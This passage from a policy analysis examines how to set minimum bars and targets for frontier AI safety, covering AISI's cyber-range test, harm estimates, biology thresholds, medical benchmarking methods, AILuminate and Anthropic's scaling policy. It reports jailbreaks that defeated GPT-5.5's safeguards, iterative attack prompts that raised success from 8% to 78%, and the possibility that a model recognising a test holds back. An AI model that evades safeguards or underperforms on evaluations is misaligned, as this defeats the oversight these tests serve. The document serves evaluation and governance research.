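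AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the task. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs by any model. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Anterola and colleagues chose this test because it still separated the best models, was directly relevant to real attacks and had results for models from several years, although nobody outside AISI had replicated it. Cybench, the set of exercises in the fictional example from the first section, no longer separated the best models. They already solved about 93% of it, so a model with better hacking skills could hardly score higher.

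Published counts of complete runs by GPT-5.5 differ. The safety report that OpenAI released with the model on 23 April 2026 gives one in ten. A week later, AISI announced two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave three in ten and raised the count for Mythos Preview from three to six. The July paper uses two for GPT-5.5 and six for Mythos Preview, so it compares an April count with a May count.

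Three in ten is the latest of these figures and the better one to use. AISI attributes Mythos Preview's jump to a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) but gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5, which may be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 20% would finish one, two or three out of ten runs about 77% of the time. Using three in ten raises the estimated harm from a model like GPT-5.5 from $55.9 billion to $58.9 billion and narrows Mythos Preview's lead from 3:1 to 2:1.

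A larger problem is that the practice network is much easier to attack than a real one. It has no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI says it cannot tell from this test whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The harm calculation still uses the 60% as the success rate against large companies.

The paper also estimates the same quantity by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack, from first access to final damage. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure from the test, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement. Using 8.4% lowers the added harm from ransomware at large companies from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The total would fall only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other common crime.

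### The proposed trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company should have to strengthen its safeguards if its model completes the whole 32-step attack even once. The test would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the same supporting software for every model, and a number of attempts set in advance.

They call this a "minimum floor" in the sense that every company would have to react at this point or earlier. In this report's terms, it is a common capability threshold rather than a minimum safety bar, and it does not specify how good the stronger safeguards must be.

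They chose zero as the dividing line for practical reasons. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so a first completion marks a real change in what models can do. A cut-off such as 5% would require defending that exact number, which companies could dispute endlessly. OpenAI or AISI had also independently identified the first two models to complete the attack as a meaningful step up in danger.

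Fixing the token budget matters because models do better with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed budget, a company could stay below the trigger by testing its model with fewer tokens. The drawback is that a model that scores 0 of 10 at 100 million tokens might succeed at 300 million, and a criminal gang can use as many tokens as it can afford.

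To prevent a single lucky run from setting off the trigger, the paper says it should fire only when a statistical lower bound on the completion rate is above zero. But the bound it names (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one completion, so a single lucky run is still enough. The test can also miss a model that is capable of finishing the task. A model that would finish 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 8%.

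This trigger is the lowest in a planned series. Higher triggers would cover finding unknown flaws in real software without help, and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. The authors think the open policy question now concerns those higher levels, because automated systems have already found many real flaws in open-source software.

A shared trigger might have changed what happened in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber, which required safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result from Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under that policy. Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, and Axios reported that only around 40 organisations had access. The proposed rule would have required both companies to act, but someone would still need to enforce it. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking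 its own framework, so it can't enforce a cyber threshold that the framework doesn't include.

### How far access would have to shrink

The harm calculation also gives a requirement for the safeguards. If public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year and the limit is $1 billion, the exposure scalar can be at most 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues compare this with their estimates for different ways of releasing the model:

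| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | about 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | about 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | close to 0% | less than $0.01 billion |

The 1.5% does not mean that 1.5% of the public may have an account. It concerns how much of the harm gets through, and the paper breaks this down as

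s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of would-be attackers who gain access, C is the share of the model's ability they can still use, T is how much they can use the model compared with public access, and D is the share of misuse that escapes detection. L is leakage, the exposure that remains through routes such as model theft.

Suppose, using invented values, that 5% of attackers get through the vetting, keep all of the model's ability, can use it half as much as before and escape detection 40% of the time. That gives 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. Leakage of 0.5% brings the total to 1.5%, which equals the limit. If detection then worsens so that 80% of misuse escapes it, the company's exposure rises to 2.5% and exceeds the limit. If leakage alone reached 1.5%, it would use up the whole limit even with perfect vetting.

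This figure is much closer to a minimum bar than the "floor" is, because it concerns the quality of the safeguards. It also completes the kind of pairing Campos and colleagues describe. The 32-step test measures the danger, effective exposure measures the control, and $1 billion a year is the tolerated risk.

But nobody has shown that any company meets it. The paper's exposure figures, including the 0.5% for vetted customers, are assumptions without a source. To replace them with measurements, an auditor would need to know how many impostors pass the identity checks, how often jailbreaks work, how many accounts criminals take over and how well the company protects the model's files.

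The limited evidence on filters is not reassuring. According to OpenAI, AISI took six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that defeated its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. If such a jailbreak spread among criminals and went undetected, exposure would rise back towards 100%.

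### Testing the dollar figure

The 1.5% figure is imprecise because the baseline is uncertain. If the true baseline is $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the model adds only $13.6 billion and the permitted exposure rises to 7.4%. With a $1 trillion baseline, it falls to 0.7%. The conclusion about vetted access could also easily change, because it depends on both the baseline and the assumed exposure. At the top of the baseline range, vetted access would add $0.63 billion, so doubling the assumed exposure would put it over the limit.

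The conclusion about public access is more robust. Even if the guesses about extra attempts were all 60 times too high, the total would still be above $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues also consider AI's benefits to defenders, which their main calculation ignores. The total would be $43.1 billion if better defence removed half of the added harm from phishing and other common crime, and $18.25 billion if it removed all of that harm.

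However, this robustness comes partly from how strict the limit is. A billion dollars is 0.2% of the assumed damage from cybercrime, so almost any tool that helps ordinary criminals a little would exceed the limit. Nobody could detect an increase that small in statistics that are uncertain by hundreds of billions of dollars.

The limit also comes from a different kind of measure. The paper takes the $1 billion figure from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, and compares it with a yearly total. The paper acknowledges this and calls the figure an order-of-magnitude reference. But two million phishing thefts of $10,000 each would total $20 billion, and the law would not call any of them a catastrophe.

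In their own inputs, only two pathways have an average harm above $1 billion per success: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. For these, the model adds 1.2 and 0.24 attempts a year, with success rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. Together, that is about 0.0026 extra disasters a year, or one in roughly 380 years. Attacks through suppliers could raise this rate. The inputs imply 0.35 extra successes a year at an average of $500 million, and some of those could exceed $1 billion, but we can't tell how many from the average alone. Measured by the event the law describes, public release might therefore add anywhere from one disaster every few centuries to one every several years, and we can't narrow that range using the $67.9 billion figure.

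(The baseline has a similar oddity. Its inputs imply about seven successful attacks a year costing $3 billion or more on average, even without AI. A historian of cybercrime could check that fairly quickly.)

The authors reply that the trigger does not depend on the dollar figure, because a first full completion would justify stronger safeguards even if someone revised all the estimates of harm. This is a fair defence, and they need it. By their own calculation, a model that never completes the 32-step attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, 50 times the limit, without setting off the trigger.

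But the reply also implies that the trigger was not derived from the harm calculation. The case for the trigger is that no earlier model could finish the attack, which is a good reason to examine closely any model that can. Deriving a trigger from the $1 billion limit would mean starting with phishing and fraud, which account for most of the estimated harm and which the 32-step test doesn't measure.

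### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set up the same formula but do not calculate a result. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed a complete attack of the relevant kind succeeding, and the harm per success is a hypothetical casualty count. Insurance claims could correct a bad guess about ransomware, but there is no comparable record for biological attacks.

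Defining and testing the threshold are bigger obstacles than differences in the companies' wording. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that its members' frameworks mostly contained small variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But the members had not agreed on what "significantly" means, and the Forum thought no single test was likely to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

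Anthropic had this problem with its upper threshold, which concerns expert teams and novel weapons. It said in April 2026 that, on a literal reading, "many models already" give such teams "significant help". It did not treat the threshold as crossed, because it thought the wording did not match the danger it had in mind. A threshold is not yet testable if a company can decide that meeting its wording does not count as crossing it.

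The missing measurements concern particular stages of an attack. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring materials through to delivery and avoiding detection. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. To use invented figures, if a beginner has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the other stages, the chance of overall success is 1 in 2,000. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would double this to 1 in 1,000. Any further increase would have to come from help with the other stages.

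Most existing tests cover planning and knowledge, where models already do very well. On a virology troubleshooting test, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. No comparable, widely accepted test exists for the later physical stages. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to the whole process. In these, Claude Opus 4 improved people's written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and a model that recognises a test may hold back, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could mean very little.

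A randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) illustrates how hard the missing evidence is to get. Its 153 participants were all beginners, some working with AI models and the rest with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so these percentages correspond to four people and five, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

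The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since an effect that large would have been hard to miss. But it can't rule out a doubling of a small success rate, the size of change Anthropic's warning level concerns. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

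Its models also date from mid-2025, several generations ago. Even a perfectly precise result would cover only the laboratory part of the chain. It would not show whether a beginner could get the materials or deliver a weapon, how many people would try, or how many others would die if one succeeded.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When a quantity can't be measured, the usual substitute is to ask experts for estimates through a structured process. *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) sets out how to do this for AI. As Anterola and colleagues describe it, the method has six steps: define scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose test scores that indicate danger, estimate how much AI changes each part of the model, and combine the results. The estimates come from Delphi studies, in which experts answer separately, see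 one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. The method also uses language models as simulated experts.

Each answer is a range, and the ranges have to be combined. Suppose an attack has three stages, and for each the experts give a chance of success between 30% and 70%, with 50% as their best guess. The best guesses multiply to 12.5%. The result would be 2.7% if all three chances were at the bottom of their ranges, and 34.3% if all three were at the top. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the method draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is. Anterola and colleagues postponed this step in their cyber estimate and used single values throughout.

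Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to cyberattacks in *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse*. Anterola and colleagues take nine scenarios from this work. Human experts had estimated AI's effect on only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The 8.4% success rate mentioned earlier comes from applying that scenario's stage-by-stage probabilities to the takeover of a large company's network.

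The fit is poor. Barrett and colleagues found that AI helps most with getting into a network and running malicious code there, whereas models on the 32-step test struggle most with moving between machines and getting the data out. Varying the chances for those last two stages changes the 8.4% to between about 5% and 12%. Estimates elicited from experts apply only to the scenario those experts considered, so each important pathway needs its own panel.

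For biology, Anterola and colleagues sketch a trigger that would fire when such panels' combined estimates showed AI raising the chance of a successful attack beyond a set ratio, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. Read literally, this is a cautious rule, because a doubling in as few as one simulation in ten would be enough. The increase would also have to come mainly from acquiring materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, the stages that now hold attackers back. The trigger is still only a plan, because no panel has yet produced these estimates in a form that the companies share and accept.

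Expert panels would improve on the present situation, in which a few authors or a company's own staff pick the numbers. The panels' answers would still be opinions, and in biology there are no past attacks to score them against. But panel members could be scored on smaller forecasts, such as how many people in each group of the next laboratory trial will finish. The most accurate members could then get more weight on the stages that nobody can safely test.

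## Targets derived from providers' results

People can compare providers' results even when nobody can estimate harm. In health care, agencies and professional societies have for decades collected the same figures from many doctors, hospitals and insurers and used them to set levels for everyone to reach. Some set an acceptable level and an excellent level for the same measure, which roughly correspond to a minimum bar and a target.

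### Two levels from one set of figures

Arizona's Medicaid programme covers people on low incomes through contracted health plans. The agency that runs it, AHCCCS, lists a "threshold" and a "high performing" level for each measure of care in its *CYE 2025 VBP Benchmarks*. For infants' check-ups in the first 15 months of life, the threshold is the 50th percentile of Medicaid plans nationally, which corresponds to 60.4% of infants having had their check-ups. The high-performing level is the 66.67th percentile, which corresponds to 63.3%.

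The percentiles vary a lot by measure. They are the 33.33rd and 50th for timely prenatal care, and the 66.67th and 75th for follow-up within a week of an emergency visit for mental illness. AHCCCS picks a percentile after comparing its own plans' results with the national ones, and it considers feedback from the plans. It is therefore still deciding how hard the bar should be, even though a percentile may look objective.

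A percentile also shows only how a plan ranks against others. In a plan that just meets the infant threshold, about 40% of infants have not had all their check-ups, and at the high-performing level more than a third still haven't. AHCCCS takes the 50th percentile from earlier data and keeps it fixed, so every plan in Arizona can pass. If the agency recalculated it from each year's results, half the country's plans would always fall below it, however good they became.

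*Practice visitations in primary care to improve performance of cardiovascular risk management* describes a group of Dutch family practices that used averages instead of percentiles. The group defined its "minimal norm" as two standard deviations below its mean and "best practice" as one standard deviation above it. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.) If practices average 80% on some measure and the standard deviation is 5 points, the minimal norm is 70% and best practice is 85%. If the results follow a bell curve, about 2% of practices would miss the minimal norm and about 16% would reach best practice.

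Van Ramshorst, Giani and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking of robotic and laparoscopic spleen-preserving distal pancreatectomy*, compared two methods of setting benchmarks, using the same records of 1,230 keyhole operations on the pancreas at 32 European centres. One method identified the best results that had proved achievable, and the other set a cut-off for acceptable results. A centre on the wrong side of the cut-off may need closer attention.

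| Operations without a robot | Best achievable | Acceptable cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Major complications | 5.1% | 20.4% |
| Serious leaks from the pancreas | 3.6% | 23.8% |
| Readmission to hospital | 2.9% | 20% |

A hospital where 15% of patients have major complications is acceptable by this standard, although its rate is three times the target. The cut-off is lenient even though the researchers calculated it from low-risk patients at busy centres, while the target covers all patients. As with arsenic in drinking water, a provider can miss the target by a wide margin and continue operating.

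### The Achievable Benchmark of Care

The target in the pancreas study comes from a method that researchers in Alabama developed in the 1990s. Until then, according to *Achievable benchmarks of care* (1999), benchmarking had relied on somebody's opinion of who the leaders in a field were. The paper's alternative has to be measurable, demonstrably attainable, and calculated from data by a rule fixed in advance. The calculation goes like this:

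1. Adjust each provider's success rate to (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).
2. Rank the providers by adjusted rate, best first.
3. Go down the list until the selected providers account for at least 10% of all cases.
4. Add up those providers' actual successes and divide by their actual cases. The result is the benchmark.

The adjustment in step 1 adds one success and one failure to every provider's record. A doctor who had only two patients and treated both correctly goes from 100% to 75% (3 out of 4). For a doctor with 1,000 patients, the adjustment changes almost nothing. Without the adjustment, doctors with very few patients would fill the top of the list.

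Suppose five invented AI providers take one shared test, which counts how often a model refuses a dangerous request:

| Provider | Requests refused | Plain rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 100% | 91.7% |
| B | 1,164 of 1,200 | 97% | 96.9% |
| C | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 95.0% |
| D | 4,400 of 5,000 | 88% | 88.0% |
| E | 1,600 of 2,000 | 80% | 80.0% |

There are 10,210 cases in total, so the selected providers must cover at least 1,021. B ranks first after the adjustment, and its 1,200 cases alone meet that minimum. The target is therefore B's actual rate, 97%.

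A drops to third place despite its perfect score because it has only ten cases. This is reasonable because a model that refuses only 80% of such requests would still score ten out of ten about one time in nine. A would need 31 refusals in a row to overtake B. Even then, the rule would have to add B to reach 10% of cases, and the pooled target would rise only to 97.1%.

Showing people such a target seems to change what they do. Kiefe and colleagues (2001), in *Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback*, ran a randomised trial with 70 community doctors in Alabama and 2,978 of their diabetic patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. All the doctors received a review of their patients' charts and feedback on their own performance, and half of them also saw the achievable benchmark.

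Flu vaccination rose from 40% to 58% among patients of the doctors who saw the benchmark and from 40% to 46% among the other doctors' patients, a difference of about 12 percentage points. After adjustment for earlier care, the odds of vaccination were 1.57 times as high in the benchmark group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.96). The odds were 1.33 times as high for foot examinations and for tests of long-term blood sugar. The difference in cholesterol and triglyceride tests became statistically significant only after a further adjustment for the doctors' characteristics.

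This trial is good evidence that a peer-based target can motivate people, but weaker evidence that one would have the same effect on AI companies. A doctor can give more flu vaccines largely by deciding to, while a company may not know how to make its model recognise a chemical weapons request disguised as homework. The trial measured whether patients received care, and didn't test whether a 97% rate is enough. It would also be hard to repeat with frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into two groups.

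Hospitals still use the method. *New Benchmarks Based on Top Performers Aim for Achievable Excellence* (Lurie Children's, 2026) announces targets for children's emergency departments, calculated from electronic health records. Elizabeth Alpern, who led the study, said that using average performance as a benchmark "fails to motivate progress toward an achievable goal". *Achievable Benchmarks of Care in Low-Value Care Delivery in Children's Hospitals* (2025) uses 16 measures of care that patients would be better off without.

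### Applying it to a handful of companies

In the invented example, B's rate alone sets the target. If B leaves the market, C becomes the best provider and the target falls from 97% to 95%, although no model has changed. B also has no reason to improve, because it always meets a target set by its own rate.

Real results make the difficulty plainer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of eight developers' models on one safety test from Stanford, where 1 is the maximum. (These are models from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced several of them.)

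| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 |

If all eight models answer the same questions, each accounts for 12.5% of the cases. The top model alone then meets the 10% requirement, so the benchmark is the highest score, 0.93. This happens whenever ten or fewer providers take the same test in full, so for frontier AI the four steps usually give the top score. Requiring 25% of the cases would average the top two scores, giving a benchmark of about 0.915 that depends a little less on one company.

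Having few providers weakens the statistics more than it weakens the idea of an achievable target. If one company has reached 0.93 on a fair test, then 0.93 is achievable, however few competitors it has. An agency can also record that score and keep it as the target if the leading company leaves the market.

It matters more whether the test is really the same for everyone. Suppose each company had written its own requests, some plain and some disguised:

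| | Plain requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider B | 1,127 of 1,150 (98%) | 37 of 50 (74%) | 97% |
| Provider D | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 3,410 of 4,000 (85%) | 88% |

D does better than B on both kinds of request, but its overall result is nine points worse because most of its requests were disguised. A target based on overall results would therefore come from B.

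Hospitals have a version of this problem because some treat sicker patients than others, and the original method doesn't account for that. *Estimating the optimal rate of adjuvant chemotherapy utilization* applied the method to chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery and found that adjusting for differences between patients halved the apparent shortfall in treatment. The problem is easier to solve for AI companies than for hospitals, because an outside tester can give every model identical requests.

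A shared test can also be too easy. *Benchmarking the American Society of Breast Surgeon Member Performance* reports that the method gave a benchmark of 100% on six measures of breast surgery, so any miss counted as something that should never happen. A score of 100% might be a fair goal for a chemical weapons test, but if every leading model reaches it, the test probably needs harder questions.

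Companies may also choose which results to publish. In the invented example, if E withheld its 80%, the median would rise from 95% to 96%, and nobody would know that E's model complies with one dangerous request in five. The achievable benchmark would stay at 97% because it uses only the top of the list, but it is more vulnerable to inflated high scores. If B ran the test on ten versions of its safeguards and reported the luckiest result, that result would become everyone's target.

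Arizona's percentiles come from audited rates, and its contractors must calculate their own rates by a national specification. The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring every provider to report the result of its first full run on the released model and to let an auditor see the logs. This rule matters even more for a minimum bar than for a target, because the providers most likely to miss the bar have the strongest reason not to report.

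None of this helps if the whole field is unsafe. On the five invented results, the Dutch group's formula gives a mean of 92%, a standard deviation of 8 points and a minimal norm of 76%. All five providers pass, including E, which answered 400 dangerous requests out of 2,000. (The same formula puts "best practice" slightly above 100%, so not even a perfect model could reach it. Formulas built for large groups of practices behave strangely with five.)

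The achievable benchmark is stricter, but it cannot show that a level is safe either. The first section used an invented minimum bar of 98%. The 97% target is below that bar, so a provider could meet the target and still have to withhold its model. The peer benchmark is useful only when it is higher than a minimum based on harm. If it is lower, nobody has yet shown a safe enough model at scale, and the target has to be based on something other than current practice.

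### Meeting several targets at once

A refusal rate can't be a provider's only target, because a model that refuses every request scores 100%. The provider needs at least a second measure, such as the share of harmless chemistry questions that the model answers. Adding privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and a few others gives the provider a list of targets, possibly each taken from a different company.

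In *How are medical groups identified as high-performing?*, Ahluwalia, Damberg and colleagues (2019) looked at 58 medical groups in Minnesota and four areas of performance: quality of care, cost, access to appointments, and patients' experience. The four areas contained nine measures, and a group had to do well on every measure in an area to count as a high performer there.

| Ranking required on every measure | Groups that qualified, out of 58 |
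|---|---|
| Top 25% | 0 |
| Top 35% | 0 |
| Top 40% | 1 |
| Top 50% | 2 |

Only two of the 58 groups were in the top half on all nine measures. If the measures were independent, each group would have a 1 in 512 chance of achieving this, and the expected number of such groups would be about 0.1. Good performance on different measures therefore does go together to some extent, but not nearly enough to produce many all-round leaders.

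Fixed scores did not solve the problem. No group reached 70% on every measure, three reached 60%, and 16 reached 50%. Ahluwalia and colleagues then set a different cut-off for each measure, adjusted to avoid having nearly every group pass or none. Two groups qualified in all four areas. This is a sensible way to explore data but a poor way to set a bar, because the standard then depends partly on the results being judged.

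The choice of areas also affected which groups looked best. With these adjusted cut-offs, seven groups did well on quality and patients' experience, but only three of the seven also did well on quality and cost. An AI company could similarly publicise whichever combination of tests puts it first.

Targets that are achievable individually may not all be achievable together. Stelling and colleagues' peer ceiling, for instance, was 20 points above the best real framework. The gap is much smaller on the Stanford test. GPT-5 led on system and operational risks with 0.98, against 0.81 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Claude led on content safety with 0.88, against 0.83 for GPT-5. Averaging the best scores in the four categories gives about 0.945, barely above GPT-5's 0.93.

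But caution improves scores in all four of those categories, so the scores were always likely to rise together. Targets are harder to set for measures that conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes recent studies in which training methods meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, such as reducing accuracy while improving safety. One remedy is to calculate each target only from providers that meet the minimum on every other measure. The refusal target would then exclude a company that refuses 99% of dangerous requests by refusing most chemistry questions.

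Minimum bars, like targets, are harder to meet in combination. If 90% of models would pass each of five bars, and failures on them are unrelated, only 59% would pass all five. That may be inconvenient for providers, but a model that would help someone make a weapon is no safer for having good privacy protections. Providers can balance a missed target against other targets, but they can't do this with minimum bars based on harm.

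### What AI companies' results can support

Calculating peer-based targets requires many providers, a common test and someone independent to check the answers. Most published data on AI lack at least one of these.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, are the most detailed source. They cover topics from refusal rates to hacking exercises, but each company largely chooses its own tests and runs most of them itself. Outside testers check some results, and their figures can differ from the company's, as AISI's did for GPT-5.5 in the last section. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on standard tests of ability, while their reporting on responsible-AI tests "remains sparse". It also reports that companies' average score on a transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. A peer ranking based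 on system cards would therefore be missing many results, and the available ones would come from different tests.

AILuminate comes closer to what Arizona has. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, developed it with a working group of outside researchers and engineers. The test sends a chat model written requests in 12 hazard areas, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A set of specially trained AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small share of those judgments. MLCommons keeps 12,000 requests secret for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice, so a company can't simply train its model on the official ones.

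Most of the grades compare a model with a reference. To get it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights and uses the worse of their two scores. If that reference gave unsafe answers to 2% of requests (an invented figure), the grades would work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0–12 |
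| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A model with 108 unsafe answers is rated Very Good. If the reference improved to 1%, the same answers would be rated only Good. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard for everyone, which is useful in a target.

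The scale is less suitable for a minimum bar. Its design guarantees that at least two of the small open models earn Good or better. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests, a model at 10% would earn Very Good while giving 1,200 unsafe answers in the official test. Yet Ghosh and colleagues say the overall grade is meant to help people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. To make that decision, a buyer needs the percentage as well as the grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* includes a warning that a good grade means low risk compared with the reference, not an absence of risk.

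Excellent is the only grade with a fixed level, so it is the natural candidate for a target that doesn't depend on peers, but it is also the grade most affected by marking errors. The developers tuned the automatic judges to avoid passing unsafe answers, so the judges wrongly flag a fair number of safe ones. If they flagged 1% of safe answers (again an invented figure), a perfect model would appear to give 120 unsafe answers, ten times the limit for Excellent. The relative grades are less affected because the judges also wrongly flag some of the reference model's safe answers, so much of the error cancels out.

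Of the 15 systems in MLCommons' list of official results, all models from 2024 or earlier, none got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two Mistral models got Fair on their own and Good with a filter that checks their output. A target therefore has to name the whole system that people use, including filters, and a company that removes the filter for some customers should test that version separately.

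AILuminate is more independent than a system card, since the companies neither write the official questions nor mark the answers. But it is not fully separate from the industry. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the paper, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. The secret questions and fixed marking rules protect against the more obvious conflicts of interest.

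The bigger limitation is that the test is designed around a user with little or moderate knowledge who sends a single message. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted the attack to a particular model would get far more unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Stanford HAI found that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good in normal use, but that every tested model did worse under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons has a draft jailbreak test, but it covers unnamed open-weight models, so nobody can yet use it to set a target from named providers' results.

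OpenAI has published a different kind of figure, for conversations with people in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, the company gave the share of responses that showed its "desired behavior" in automated tests, before and after an update to GPT-5:

| Kind of conversation | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
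| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% | 97% |

These numbers are unusually useful because they concern a harm that the company can observe among its own users. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. But the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 9% of responses that fell short on suicide and self-harm is not the failure rate in ordinary use. No other provider has results on the same test to compare, so the four-step method would return OpenAI's own 91%.

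OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, wrote the tests and ran them. It also consulted more than 170 clinicians, some of whom rated the models' responses, which is a real check even though the company recruited them. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a rival company whose model scored 94% on suicide and self-harm might have a better model than OpenAI's, or might have used a definition of good behaviour that was easier for its model to meet.

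## Safety goals that a company sets for itself

A company can also set its own safety goals without basing them on a regulator's limit or a rival's score. Anthropic has done this publicly since February 2026. It gives each goal a date and logs what happened to it, so outsiders can follow how such goals work out for at least one company.

The goals are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February.

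### Three layers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates protections, goals and industry-wide recommendations, which the old policy combined. Anthropic will maintain the protections whatever its rivals do. It publishes the goals, which are meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable", in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and does not treat them as hard commitments. It promises to follow the recommendations only under certain conditions.

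The policy's entry on "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons illustrates all three. It applies once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A separate entry covers new kinds of weapon, which would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The goal in the middle row comes from the Roadmap.

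| Layer | What it asks for | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained whatever rivals do | Filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen requests and answers; control over who is exempt from them; continued testing for jailbreaks; security controls | Anthropic "will maintain or improve" them, though details may change |
| Public goal | By 1 January 2027, an in-house method that finds ways round the filters at least as well as all outside bounty hunters combined | Anthropic reports on progress and may change the goal |
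| Industry recommendation | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it | Anthropic expects to meet it but gives no guarantee |

The maintained protections are the nearest thing here to a minimum bar, and the public goal is a target. Anthropic judges the maintained protections against the filters it switched on in May 2025, so if attackers have improved since then, equally robust filters may let more through. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The first section argued that bars for severe risks should be based on harm. Only the industry recommendation sets a standard of that kind, and it is the layer that binds Anthropic least.

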